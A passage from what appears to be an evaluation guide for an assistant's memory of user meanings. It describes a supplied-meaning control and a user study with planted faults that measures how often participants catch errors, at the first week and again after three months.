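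**A supplied-meaning control** puts the correct meaning directly into the request. If the assistant still fails, it has trouble using the meaning, but if it succeeds, it probably failed earlier because it hadn't saved the meaning or couldn't find it. DyadMem makes a similar comparison between its two conditions.

### Whether users still check

The last part of the test needs real people, because a simulated user may read every line of every reply. Participants can work in a practice account where nothing reaches anyone outside. They should know beforehand that some replies may contain mistakes, but not which ones.

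The tester plants two kinds of fault. In some replies the assistant states a wrong reading, such as "I've shared the folder with the boys (your sons)". The share of these errors that participants correct before they finish is d, the chance in the earlier cost rule that a user catches an error in a stated assumption. The tester also uses this share to work out how many silent errors to record for an assistant that often states its readings.

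In other replies, the assistant interprets the user's meaning correctly but makes a different mistake, such as using February's invoice instead of March's. The tester compares how often participants catch this mistake after the assistant has assumed a meaning, stated it or asked about it. Zheng and colleagues found that people who had answered questions accepted more faulty replies, so asking more questions may prevent misunderstandings but make users more likely to miss other mistakes.

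Some replies should contain no fault at all. Otherwise a participant who rejects everything would look like a careful reader.

The tester should run this check in the first week and again after three months. If people catch fewer faults the second time, more of the assistant's errors will go unnoticed, even if its error rate hasn't changed.
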